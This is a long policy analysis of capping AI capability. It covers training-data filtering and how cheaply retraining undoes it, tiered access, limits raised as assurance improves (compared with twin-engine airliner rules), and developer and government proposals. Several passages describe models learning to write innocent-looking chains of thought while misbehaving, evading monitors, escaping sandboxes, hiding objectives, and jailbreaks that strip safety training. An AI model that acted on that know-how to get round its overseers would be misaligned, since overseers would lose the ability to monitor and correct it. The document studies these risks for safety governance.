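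Removing whole documents also discards useful text, because a dangerous sentence may appear in a long and useful article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field and tried to preserve knowledge of the neighbouring field of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model did, which eases the worry that a model without the hazardous knowledge can't recognise a dangerous request.

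Some developers already filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. An outside body couldn't certify a targeted cap without knowing what the developer had removed and how it had checked the result.

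### Storing the knowledge where developers can delete it

Every filter misses some documents, and a large model may learn a lot from a few. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a method that tolerates such mistakes. They let the model see the hazardous text but steer what it learns into a part of the network that they later delete:

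1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the hazardous field.
2. Let text that is clearly hazardous change only the reserved part.
3. Switch off the reserved part for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. Train the whole network as usual on everything else, including text that nobody has labelled.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

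The method still works when some hazardous documents are left unlabelled, because the reserved part of the model soon specialises. Once that part handles most of a subject, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes the same part. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

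They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and deleted its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general knowledge, it knew less biology than models trained on filtered articles. The method required about 5% more compute. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers tested only their text prediction, so nobody knows whether the method would stop a frontier model from helping with a real weapon.

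### How much retraining restores the knowledge

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table compares this method with others by how much hazardous text a model had to be trained on before it caught up with an unfiltered model.

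| Experiment | Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Storing biology in a part that is later deleted | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
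| | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The two experiments used different texts and models, so figures can be compared only within each experiment. Suppression raised the retraining needed to about 20 times that for filtering alone, but to only 3 times in the smallest model, which is encouraging for larger models. But 2 million tokens is only as long as perhaps fifteen or twenty books, and an attacker who could obtain that much suitable text would have little trouble paying for the computing.

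The same is true of the more resistant models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had the right data could undo that filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 300 million tokens is not much, and expect the data to be harder to get than the computing. They point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, even though its contents are fairly harmless.

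Scarce data offers less protection in models of biology itself, because researchers share viral sequences in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out all viral proteins. The largest became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed as good on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability took at most about $80 of computing. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a similar gap, because its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that less than one GPU-hour of retraining made its predictions for such viruses as good as those for harmless DNA, even for a species left out of the retraining.

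A filter is therefore more useful when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders can then retrain the model only through the developer's service, if at all, and the developer can refuse their requests. For public weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but recommends combining it with others.

### Limits on access

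A developer can restrict who gets to use hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. OpenAI restricts the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, so most customers can't use all of the model's capabilities.

This approach suits fields where people can use the same knowledge to protect or to harm. For example, a hospital's security team may need a model that can find flaws in the hospital's network. The team can get access to one after vetting, while the public version refuses such requests.

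But the knowledge is still in the model. A safety case for the public version has to rest on a control argument, namely that the safeguards will stop misuse. That argument fails if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200.

Their own proposal would sort all AI systems, and the people who may use them, into three tiers:

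| Tier | Users | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anyone may use the system, even anonymously, and download its weights |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Users register, and the provider records what they do; controls tighten as capability rises |
| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | The provider logs all use and can revoke access; the weights stay private |

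A system's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose can each indicate a different tier, and the highest one applies. A small model for running a power station would belong in Tier 3 even if its general ability were modest. Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify the tiers. A model whose safeguards don't survive retraining would get the narrowest access in its tier or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

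Developers can also combine removal with restricted access. The method of Shilov and colleagues produces two models from one training run. Vetted users get the complete network, and everyone else gets a reduced version with the reserved part deleted. A thief who copied only the reduced version would not get the deleted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same filtered model but letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.

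### What a targeted cap preserves

The case for targeted caps is that most uses of AI don't need the dangerous knowledge. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to proposals for an international project that would control all frontier development. Forethought objects that such a project would hold back the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous ones. It proposes limiting the project's monopoly to training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at particular abilities, such as automating AI research or designing pathogens. Companies could do other frontier work under supervision.

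Forethought also wants governments to speed up the development of AI abilities that would help people cope with other AI advances, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could fund this work with grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that reaches a set standard. A general cap on capability might delay these tools, which would help people raise the cap safely.

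Forethought itself names two main difficulties. The list of prohibited abilities may omit something dangerous, and other people may add a prohibited ability to a permitted model. The retraining experiments show how few resources this addition can require. In the article, which is a work in progress, Forethought accepts that these problems may be too hard to solve.

### Where ignorance of one field is not enough

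An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. An extra safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of hazardous text largely prevented this, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied text together. The researchers add that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. This is reassuring when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so for a long project where the hard part is understanding and combining many papers.

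A strong model may also infer facts that were removed from its training data. Suppose a task depends on four missing facts, and the model can infer each one independently with probability p. It infers all four with probability p⁴, which is less than 1% if p is 30% but 41% if p is 80%. The same filter would therefore give much less protection in a model that reasons better.

A cap has to keep the absolute level of ability below a limit, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is the wrong measure for it, even though experiments so far have found that the gap widens as models grow. In the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, filtered models that had seen no viral proteins labelled as such still became better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, improving 36% as much as the unfiltered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as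 an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. None of these experiments used a model that can reason for hours, so they can't settle the question for frontier models.

Cybersecurity is poorly suited to filtering for a different reason. To fix a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it and understand how an intruder could exploit it, and an attacker starts the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* expresses doubt that filtering can separate defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge. A developer could remove descriptions of famous attacks, but a model with a good grasp of operating systems and coding would still have most of what an attack requires.

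The same difficulty applies to automating AI research, the ability that worries Forethought most. Forethought fears that using AI to improve AI could speed up progress until nobody has time to respond. But automating AI research mainly takes programming, mathematics and experiment design, which are also among the most valuable skills a model offers, so limiting them would come close to capping general capability.

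Loss of control doesn't depend on any single field of knowledge. To evade its overseers, a system needs to plan, notice when somebody is watching and perhaps deceive people. It could learn these skills from novels, business emails or ordinary software work. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage from training data. This might help a little, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents and fails for general tendencies. They cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

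Targeted caps are therefore best suited to misuse in fields such as weapons biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. They are cheap enough that a developer of a general model has little reason not to use them there. How far they let general capability rise depends on the other hazards. Let A_h(t) be the highest general capability at which current methods can show that a model is acceptably safe with respect to hazard h. A developer has to satisfy

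C ≤ A_h(t) for every h,

so the hazard with the lowest value sets the limit. On an invented scale, suppose that the values are 60 for biological misuse and 65 for loss of control. Filtering might raise the first to 80, but the developer could then go only from 60 to 65. Any further rise would have to come from better evidence about control.

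## Raising the limit as assurance improves

Developers can build more capable models only after someone has used better evidence about the most limiting hazard to set a higher limit. Aviation regulators have been raising limits for twin-engine airliners this way for about forty years. AI companies have proposed broadly similar schemes, but several lack a numerical limit, someone to judge the evidence, or both.

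### The general procedure

A cap that rises with assurance needs five steps:

1. Set a first limit that current evidence supports.
2. Write down what a developer must show to pass it, before anyone has seen the results.
3. Have someone with nothing to gain from the answer judge the evidence.
4. If the evidence is good enough, raise the limit by a bounded step.
5. Keep collecting evidence, and lower the limit if it turns out to be wrong.

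Let L be the present limit, s the largest permitted step and Â the current estimate of the assured level. The next limit is

L′ = min(Â, L + s).

Suppose the limit L is 60, the largest single increase s is 5, and the evidence seems to support a limit of 75. The limit rises only to 65, because all the evidence comes from systems at 60 or below, and extrapolating further from it is less reliable. If researchers then discover that a trusted test was faulty and cut the estimate to 55, the limit drops to 55 at once, because s restricts only increases.

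### How twin-engine airliners won longer routes

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, so the danger over an ocean is that the second engine also fails before the aircraft reaches an airport. From 1953, US rules required these airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes, enough for direct routes across the North Atlantic. These approvals became known as ETOPS, from "extended-range twin-engine operations".

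The regulators' main measure is how often an engine shuts down in flight, for whatever reason:

| Year | Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Highest acceptable shutdown rate | Rough risk of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 1 in 100 million |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | 1 in 420 million |
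| 2011 (Boeing 777) | 330 minutes | 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours | 1 in 900 million |

The last column is a simple calculation. If each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour, and reaching an airport on one engine takes T hours, the risk of losing both is about

2λ × λT = 2λ²T.

Either engine may stop first, so the rate of first failures is 2λ, and the chance that the other engine stops within the next T hours is λT. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent and that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow. Between 1985 and 2011 the permitted time nearly tripled, but the risk fell about ninefold because the engines had to be five times as reliable. At the 1985 shutdown rate, a 330-minute limit would have carried a risk of about 1 in 36 million.

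The FAA approves the combination of aircraft and engine, and separately the airline that flies it. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before it could apply for 180. In 1995, the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before any airline had carried passengers in it, based on evidence from the design and an unusually long test programme instead of a service record.

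Regulators have also lowered limits. In April 2018, the FAA cut the maximum flying time to a diversion airport for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140. It feared that if one of their Rolls-Royce engines failed, running the other at high power for hours could crack its compressor blades. The two failures would then not be independent, as the limit had assumed. Years of ordinary flights on two engines had not shown whether this would happen.

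### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into levels based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models like those of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were little more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree.

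Anthropic set security and deployment measures for each level. If a model reached a level before that level's measures were ready, the company was supposed to stop training or deploying it. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined but promised to define it before having a Level 3 model, so the company only had to write each set of criteria one level ahead.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the Level 3 measures for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model was over the threshold, but the company could no longer rule it out. Anthropic was right not to require proof of danger before applying the measures, since a developer that waits for such proof will usually act too late. The levels have been mainly of historical interest since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

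### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability levels. A model with High capability needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needed them during development. An internal group assessed the safeguards and management made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

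OpenAI examined its training more closely because of the incidents of 2026. In August, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs and checked its safeguards on them. It started the large run on 28 August. This is a bounded step in practice, although OpenAI alone decided when the evidence was sufficient.

On 29 September, the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. They do not cover internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A developer that followed them would work roughly like this:

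1. Before the run, it removes training tasks that reward cheating, and uses checkpoints of frontier models to look for ways out of the sandbox.
2. Staff record their dissents and describe how the run might go wrong.
3. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.
4. During the run, a monitor watches the agents. A serious alert calls a person on duty and pauses the run automatically.
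5. The developer tracks how often the model recognises tests, with set levels that block further progress.
6. After an incident, it looks for the cause and can return to an earlier version of the model.

The written evidence should ideally amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would greatly improve on present practice but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the list goes through known kinds of failure. He would also give more people a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, and would treat attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

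By 18 November, OpenAI had made part of this routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a sandbox, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. At the research stage, the company relies mostly on containment because it cannot yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. The reviews restrict how a model may be used at each stage but do not limit how capable the next model may be.

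### The limits proposed in November 2026

Pachocki's post of 22 November proposes that developers agree on a first capability limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. According to The Free Press Journal, he hopes this will grow into a framework of successive limits. He also wants shared norms for attacking a safety case before anyone uses the model.

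Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into the company's two principles. They argue for limiting how far AI may outgrow people because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, raising the limit would require both proof of good behaviour and people who can follow what the system is doing. OpenAI therefore lists growth in human abilities as one of the things that could move the limit.

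Monitorability is a sensible first criterion because so much of the other evidence depends on it, but OpenAI's text gives no threshold for it. In a usable version, testers might hide 300 acts of sabotage in a model's work, in situations the developer has not seen, and the monitor would have to catch all of them. By the 3/n rule, this would show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 1% of such acts. The test would also need a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would otherwise pass. GPT-6 Astra would probably fail, because a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught few of its deliberate errors.

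Another problem is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, while later training strongly shapes how the model writes out its reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the perplexity limit and still make its models harder to monitor. To prevent this, the criterion would have to apply to every finished model, not only when a developer asks to pass the limit.

### Amodei's five principles

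Amodei addressed his essay of 30 November to legislators. His five principles apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party it has licensed, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
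3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet the safety and security standards for that level. If it doesn't, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

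The fifth principle is the cap. A developer that cannot show it meets the capability standards has to stop, even if nobody has demonstrated any danger. The power to block models after testing, by contrast, applies only when a model is found to be too dangerous. According to UA.News, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. He prefers capability thresholds and would let an agency set them.

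The waiting period slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each generation helps to build the next, the maximum is six generations a year with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying.

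The wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose AI cut the time to build a successor to 30 days. If work on the successor started only after the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round to 44 days and a 75-day wait to 105. The real effect would be smaller, because the company can keep working with its older models during the wait. At 14 days, the rule is mostly a trial of the procedure, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

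### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Measure | Required evidence | Judge | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours | A rate below the figure for the distance requested | Aviation regulator | The regulator refuses approval or shortens the distance |
| Anthropic's levels, 2023 | Tests of dangerous abilities | Security and deployment measures for the level | Anthropic | Anthropic stops training or deployment |
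| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Misbehaviour, recognition of tests, escapes from the sandbox | Evidence that alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate | Three OpenAI leaders | The run waits, pauses or returns to an earlier version |
| Limits proposed by Pachocki, Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Perplexity and other evaluations | Sufficient safeguards, with monitorability first | Not named | Developers stay below the limit; no penalty named |
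| Amodei's capability standards, November 2026 | Capability, with thresholds left to an agency | Safety and security standards for the level | Government authorities | The authorities can stop training or deployment |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Whether the new model is much more capable | None; 60 to 90 days must pass | An agency that can extend the wait | The agency extends the wait |

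### Missing numbers and missing judges

The November proposals are incomplete in different ways. OpenAI proposes a measure but no numerical limit and no body to judge compliance. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a date. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the later text by Altman and Brockman doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei proposes some form of judging body, which Congress would have to create or empower, but no measure or numerical limit. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers tests of capability to perplexity without naming a concrete alternative.

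OpenAI has not yet named a limit that a model could exceed. It would be unfair to expect a finished rule from texts meant to start a negotiation, and any number picked today would be partly arbitrary. The FAA's first ETOPS figures also involved judgement, but airlines could plan around 120 minutes and 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and anyone with the flight records could check whether they had complied.

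The companies are trying out parts of a system for deciding when to raise the limit. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could set the limit, but it would belong to the companies it judged. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims. One claim is that overseers could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion, and examining it is very close to testing monitorability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

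### Criteria that bend

A company that sets its own criteria can change them when they become inconvenient. About a week before Anthropic first applied its Level 3 measures in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard so that the measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The change may have been justified, since insiders are very hard to stop. But when the same company writes the standard, meets it and announces the result, outsiders can't tell whether a change fixes a flaw in the standard or just makes it easier to meet.

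Repeated attempts weaken a test even if nobody rewrites it. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits 14 slightly different versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is just over 50%. The judge therefore has to count the attempts and demand stronger evidence after each failure.

A developer could also train its models on the criterion. If the developer rewards a model whenever its chain of thought looks innocent, the model may learn to write innocent text while it misbehaves. Its monitorability would then appear to improve while actually getting worse. OpenAI's September guidelines address this by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score the model in training.

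Legal force would help only if the authority can judge the substance of what companies report. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk reports in Amodei's plan and decide whether they were good enough, and he doubts that anyone can write requirements that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will take some judgement, so it matters more who does the judging.

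### When the evidence lies above the limit

A cap could also prevent the experiments needed to raise it. If some failures appear only in more capable models, researchers can't study them without building such a model, but the cap forbids building one until they have studied those failures.

OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a small number of employees used a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. If a cap had kept OpenAI from building the model, the company could not have learned from these failures.

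David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, draws the opposite lesson from the company's incidents. When he resigned, he warned that learning from failures in use "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, where one mistake cannot cause a disaster. His point limits the objection, because learning from failures is acceptable only while the failures are small.

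Airlines could mostly use millions of hours on short routes as evidence for longer ones, because an engine runs much the same over Kansas as over the Atlantic. The 787 engines were an exception, since the worry was about hours of hard running on a single engine, which ordinary flights seldom involve. Most AI cases may resemble the 787's, because a more capable model can do things that no weaker model could attempt.

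One reply is to allow a little research above the limit. In a bounded step, a developer could train a model slightly beyond the limit, keep it in a sandbox without internet access, and use it only for safety tests, much as an aircraft manufacturer flies a prototype before it is certified. The model could still be stolen or escape. A company could also label most ordinary development as research, so a judge would have to approve each exception and decide when it ended.

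Researchers can also study part of the problem with models below the limit. A powerful system is hard to oversee largely because it is more capable than its overseer, and researchers can reproduce that gap by weakening the overseer. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the error-filled answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 ended up close to GPT-3.5's level, far better than the weaker model. It did much less well at learning which chatbot answers people prefer.

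Some researchers test auditing methods by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Experiments like this can show that an auditing method works on known cases, and regulators could require such evidence before they let anyone rely on the method for a stronger model.

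In September Amodei called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well, and thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Capped models can also do some of this work, such as writing tests, searching logs for misbehaviour and attacking a sandbox. Anthropic's 14-day trial already allows for such work.

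These replies are good reasons to think a cap need not stay stuck at its starting level. They are less convincing about how far it could rise, because a method that works on today's models may fail on a model with abilities nobody has listed, and only a test at the next level would reveal the failure. The safety work may also be slow. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not enough to keep up with the fastest pretraining progress he thinks possible. Under a cap, pretraining would have to wait for the safety work to catch up.

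## Whether the cap amounts to a halt

If pretraining has to wait for safety work, the length of the wait determines whether the cap is a middle option between halting and building freely. Some critics believe that no honest assessment would let anyone build beyond today's models, so the cap would be a halt in practice. Others expect developers to set the limit just above whatever they want to build next, which would let them build freely.

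### The assured level and the frontier

If current methods can only certify a capability level below that of the best existing models, the cap requires more than a halt, because developers have to withdraw models that people already use. Senator Chris Van Hollen made such a demand in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he wanted GPT-6 Astra removed from public use immediately if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety and monitor it effectively.

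A regulator need not withdraw a model entirely. Since A differs between uses, it could let the model go on answering questions in a chat window but forbid anyone to run it as an agent. It could also exempt existing models, as Scher and colleagues do with those that exceed their compute cap. One reason to exempt only existing models is that better algorithms and data may make a new model much more capable than an existing one trained with the same compute. The exemption looks inconsistent if the new model is no more capable, since it should then be no more dangerous.

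If the level that assurance methods can certify equals the frontier level of capability and stays there, the cap is a halt at the frontier. If the certifiable level rises, but more slowly than capability would without a cap, the cap is a slowdown. If it rises at least as fast as developers can build, they only have to pay for the tests.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, has been rising by about 15 points a year. If better assurance supports only 5 more points a year, progress that now takes one year would take three. If the certifiable level, A, starts d points below the frontier and rises by a points a year, the cap would bar developers from building a model better than the current best for d/a years.

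| A today, compared with the frontier | Yearly rise in A | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points below | 5 points | Two years without a better model, then a slowdown |
| Level | 0 | A halt with no end |
| Level | 5 points | A year's progress takes three years |
| 5 points above | 5 points | No effect for six months, then a slowdown |
| Level or above | 15 points or more | No effect |

The values for A are invented, since nobody has measured assurance in index points. A would move unevenly. A better way to read a model's internal activity might raise A by 20 points within months, and the discovery that a trusted test was faulty might erase several years' gains. The same cap could therefore amount to a halt one year and have no effect the next.

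### How the choice of standard decides the matter

Where A lies depends mostly on how much evidence the judge demands. The table applies three standards to Astra.

| Standard | What the developer has to show | Result for Astra | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures | At most one such failure in a billion hours | Fails, because no existing method can show so low a rate for a general-purpose model | Developers withdraw Astra, and probably most older models, from every use where a failure could be catastrophic |
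| Inability argument | The model could not do the harm even without safeguards | Fails for cyberattacks, holds better for new biological weapons | Developers go back to models that are worse at hacking |
| The developer's own risk report | Safeguards that, in the developer's judgement, "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, as OpenAI puts it | Passes, since OpenAI released it | Developers carry on |

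The evidence about Astra is the same in every row. A is far below F under the aviation standard, somewhat below it under the inability argument, and at or above it under the developer's own report, even if outsiders are unconvinced. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. This is blunter than what the testers wrote, but roughly fair.

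The cap is a middle option only if a model near the frontier could meet its standard, but only with evidence that outsiders accept. One candidate standard is a control argument that independent attackers have tried hard to break. It is unknown whether Astra would pass, because the UK institute had not tested whether the model can evade monitoring.

### The case for stopping at the frontier

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. On this view, no safety case for such a system could succeed, so the cap amounts to a halt.

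Scher and colleagues begin their draft agreement with this claim and argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe. Nobody can set a model's goals by hand, because training adjusts up to trillions of numbers whose workings are mostly opaque. Despite developers' efforts to solve much easier problems, users still get round safeguards, and models still exploit loopholes and lie to users. Harder problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A certifier would not help, since regulators and standards bodies don't know how to align such a system either.

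This argument concerns superintelligence, which lies above today's frontier, so it doesn't show on its own that the cap belongs at or below the frontier. It leads to a halt today only if nobody can tell how far above the frontier the danger begins. Scher and colleagues believe nobody can. They write that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, and that AI able to automate AI research might reach superintelligence within months or a few years. They therefore want a halt before such AI exists, possibly for decades. Someone who expects clear warning signs could accept everything they say about superintelligence and still put the cap somewhat above today's frontier. But OpenAI cannot say which abilities its next gains in perplexity will bring, so such signs are hard to count on.

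Many more people have endorsed a looser demand. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement on superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that stays in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and until the public firmly backs it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories.

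Signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The statement would in effect cap AI just below superintelligence, which Hardin defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers could still improve their models up to that line. Russell's reading is right if researchers can meet the statement's conditions, and the other reading is right if they can't. The conditions are also stricter than a safety case, because a sizeable minority of respected scientists could prevent a consensus. Assurance methods can't certify public buy-in either, so a system that every expert considered safe would remain illegal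 if the public didn't want it.

Parts of OpenAI's November 2026 proposal come close to this. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they also think society should decide how far AI may surpass people. But unlike the signatories, OpenAI does not specify who has to be convinced.

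### The 2023 debate over conditional pauses

Safety researchers argued about the same question in the autumn of 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft it, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has in mind a condition for ending it, and should campaign for scaling policies to include that condition. He added that even people who want a permanent stop could use a scaling policy, with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet".

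Hubinger's plan allowed for a halt. While models were too weak to take over from people, tests of their abilities would be enough. After that, a developer would have to show that it understood its model well enough to rule out hidden deception, which nobody knew how to do. If researchers didn't learn how in time, developers would have to stop at that level and move resources from scaling to interpretability. He thought companies and governments would agree to this more readily than to an immediate pause, because they would be giving up possible future gains rather than present ones.

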